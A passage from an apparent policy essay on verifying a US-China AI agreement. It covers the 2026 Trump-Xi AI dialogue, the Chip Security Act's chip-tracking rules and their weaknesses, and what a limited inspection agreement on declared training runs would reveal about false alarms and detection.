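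Governments may well behave as MAIM predicts in an emergency. But MAIM is a poor substitute for inspection, because governments would be choosing the most harmful response based on some of the least reliable evidence.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to verify anything. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The White House summary's passage on AI, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), neither defines an incident nor mentions inspections. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country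 in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival.

The tone between the United States and China became somewhat warmer in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Each country would then know more about the other's testing methods but would still have to take the other's results on trust.

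When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says there were no details of what these would be or how they would apply. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out the American sites in Mongolia that Plan A relies on. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in December.

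The United States has gone further on tracking chips, but its purpose is to keep them away from China. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

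The tracking may be fairly weak at first. The bill's methods include inspections, statements by companies and signals from the chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that using just one of these would satisfy the bill. The March 2026 version calls for "periodic" audits, so a smuggler who knew the schedule could hide the evidence. It also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

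Nvidia's trade association had called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. At the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology.

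China has treated location tracking of chips as a security threat. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, citing American lawmakers' calls for such tracking. Nvidia denied that they did. China might accept a tracking system it had helped design if the system also covered American chips, but a law written to enforce export controls against China is a poor basis for one.

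### What a first limited agreement would reveal

War on the Rocks considers a smaller agreement that would cover only declared training runs and would not slow either country down. The agreement could start at a few data centres, with a joint technical office to compare the records, and the two countries could learn a good deal from it.

Suppose each country opened 20 sites and the office checked every site once a month. If 5% of the checks on honest sites raised an alarm, there would be 24 false alarms in the first year even if nobody cheated. Investigating them would let both governments estimate the false alarm rate to within about two percentage points. It would also show how often a simple explanation was enough and how often investigators had to see something secret.

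The time governments take to resolve an alarm would be especially informative. If a typical alarm took two months, a violator with 100,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A treaty that relied on stopping forbidden training would then need a faster procedure or permission to pause the chips.

Inspectors could go a year without confirming a violation and still have missed many. To measure how often the checks miss violations, a few officials on each side could arrange harmless ones without telling the inspectors. Researchers could develop the exercise at volunteer data centres in a third country. The Lowy Institute proposes Australia, which has 160 data centres and no frontier developers to favour.

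War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance. A first agreement would show whether governments could resist that pressure after an inconclusive inspection. It would not show whether they would comply when cheating might bring a decisive advantage, because it would only require them to declare their work, and they would gain much less by breaking that rule.

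The agreement should also set a date for deciding what comes next. The negotiators of the 1963 limited test ban called it a first step, but governments did not complete a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force.
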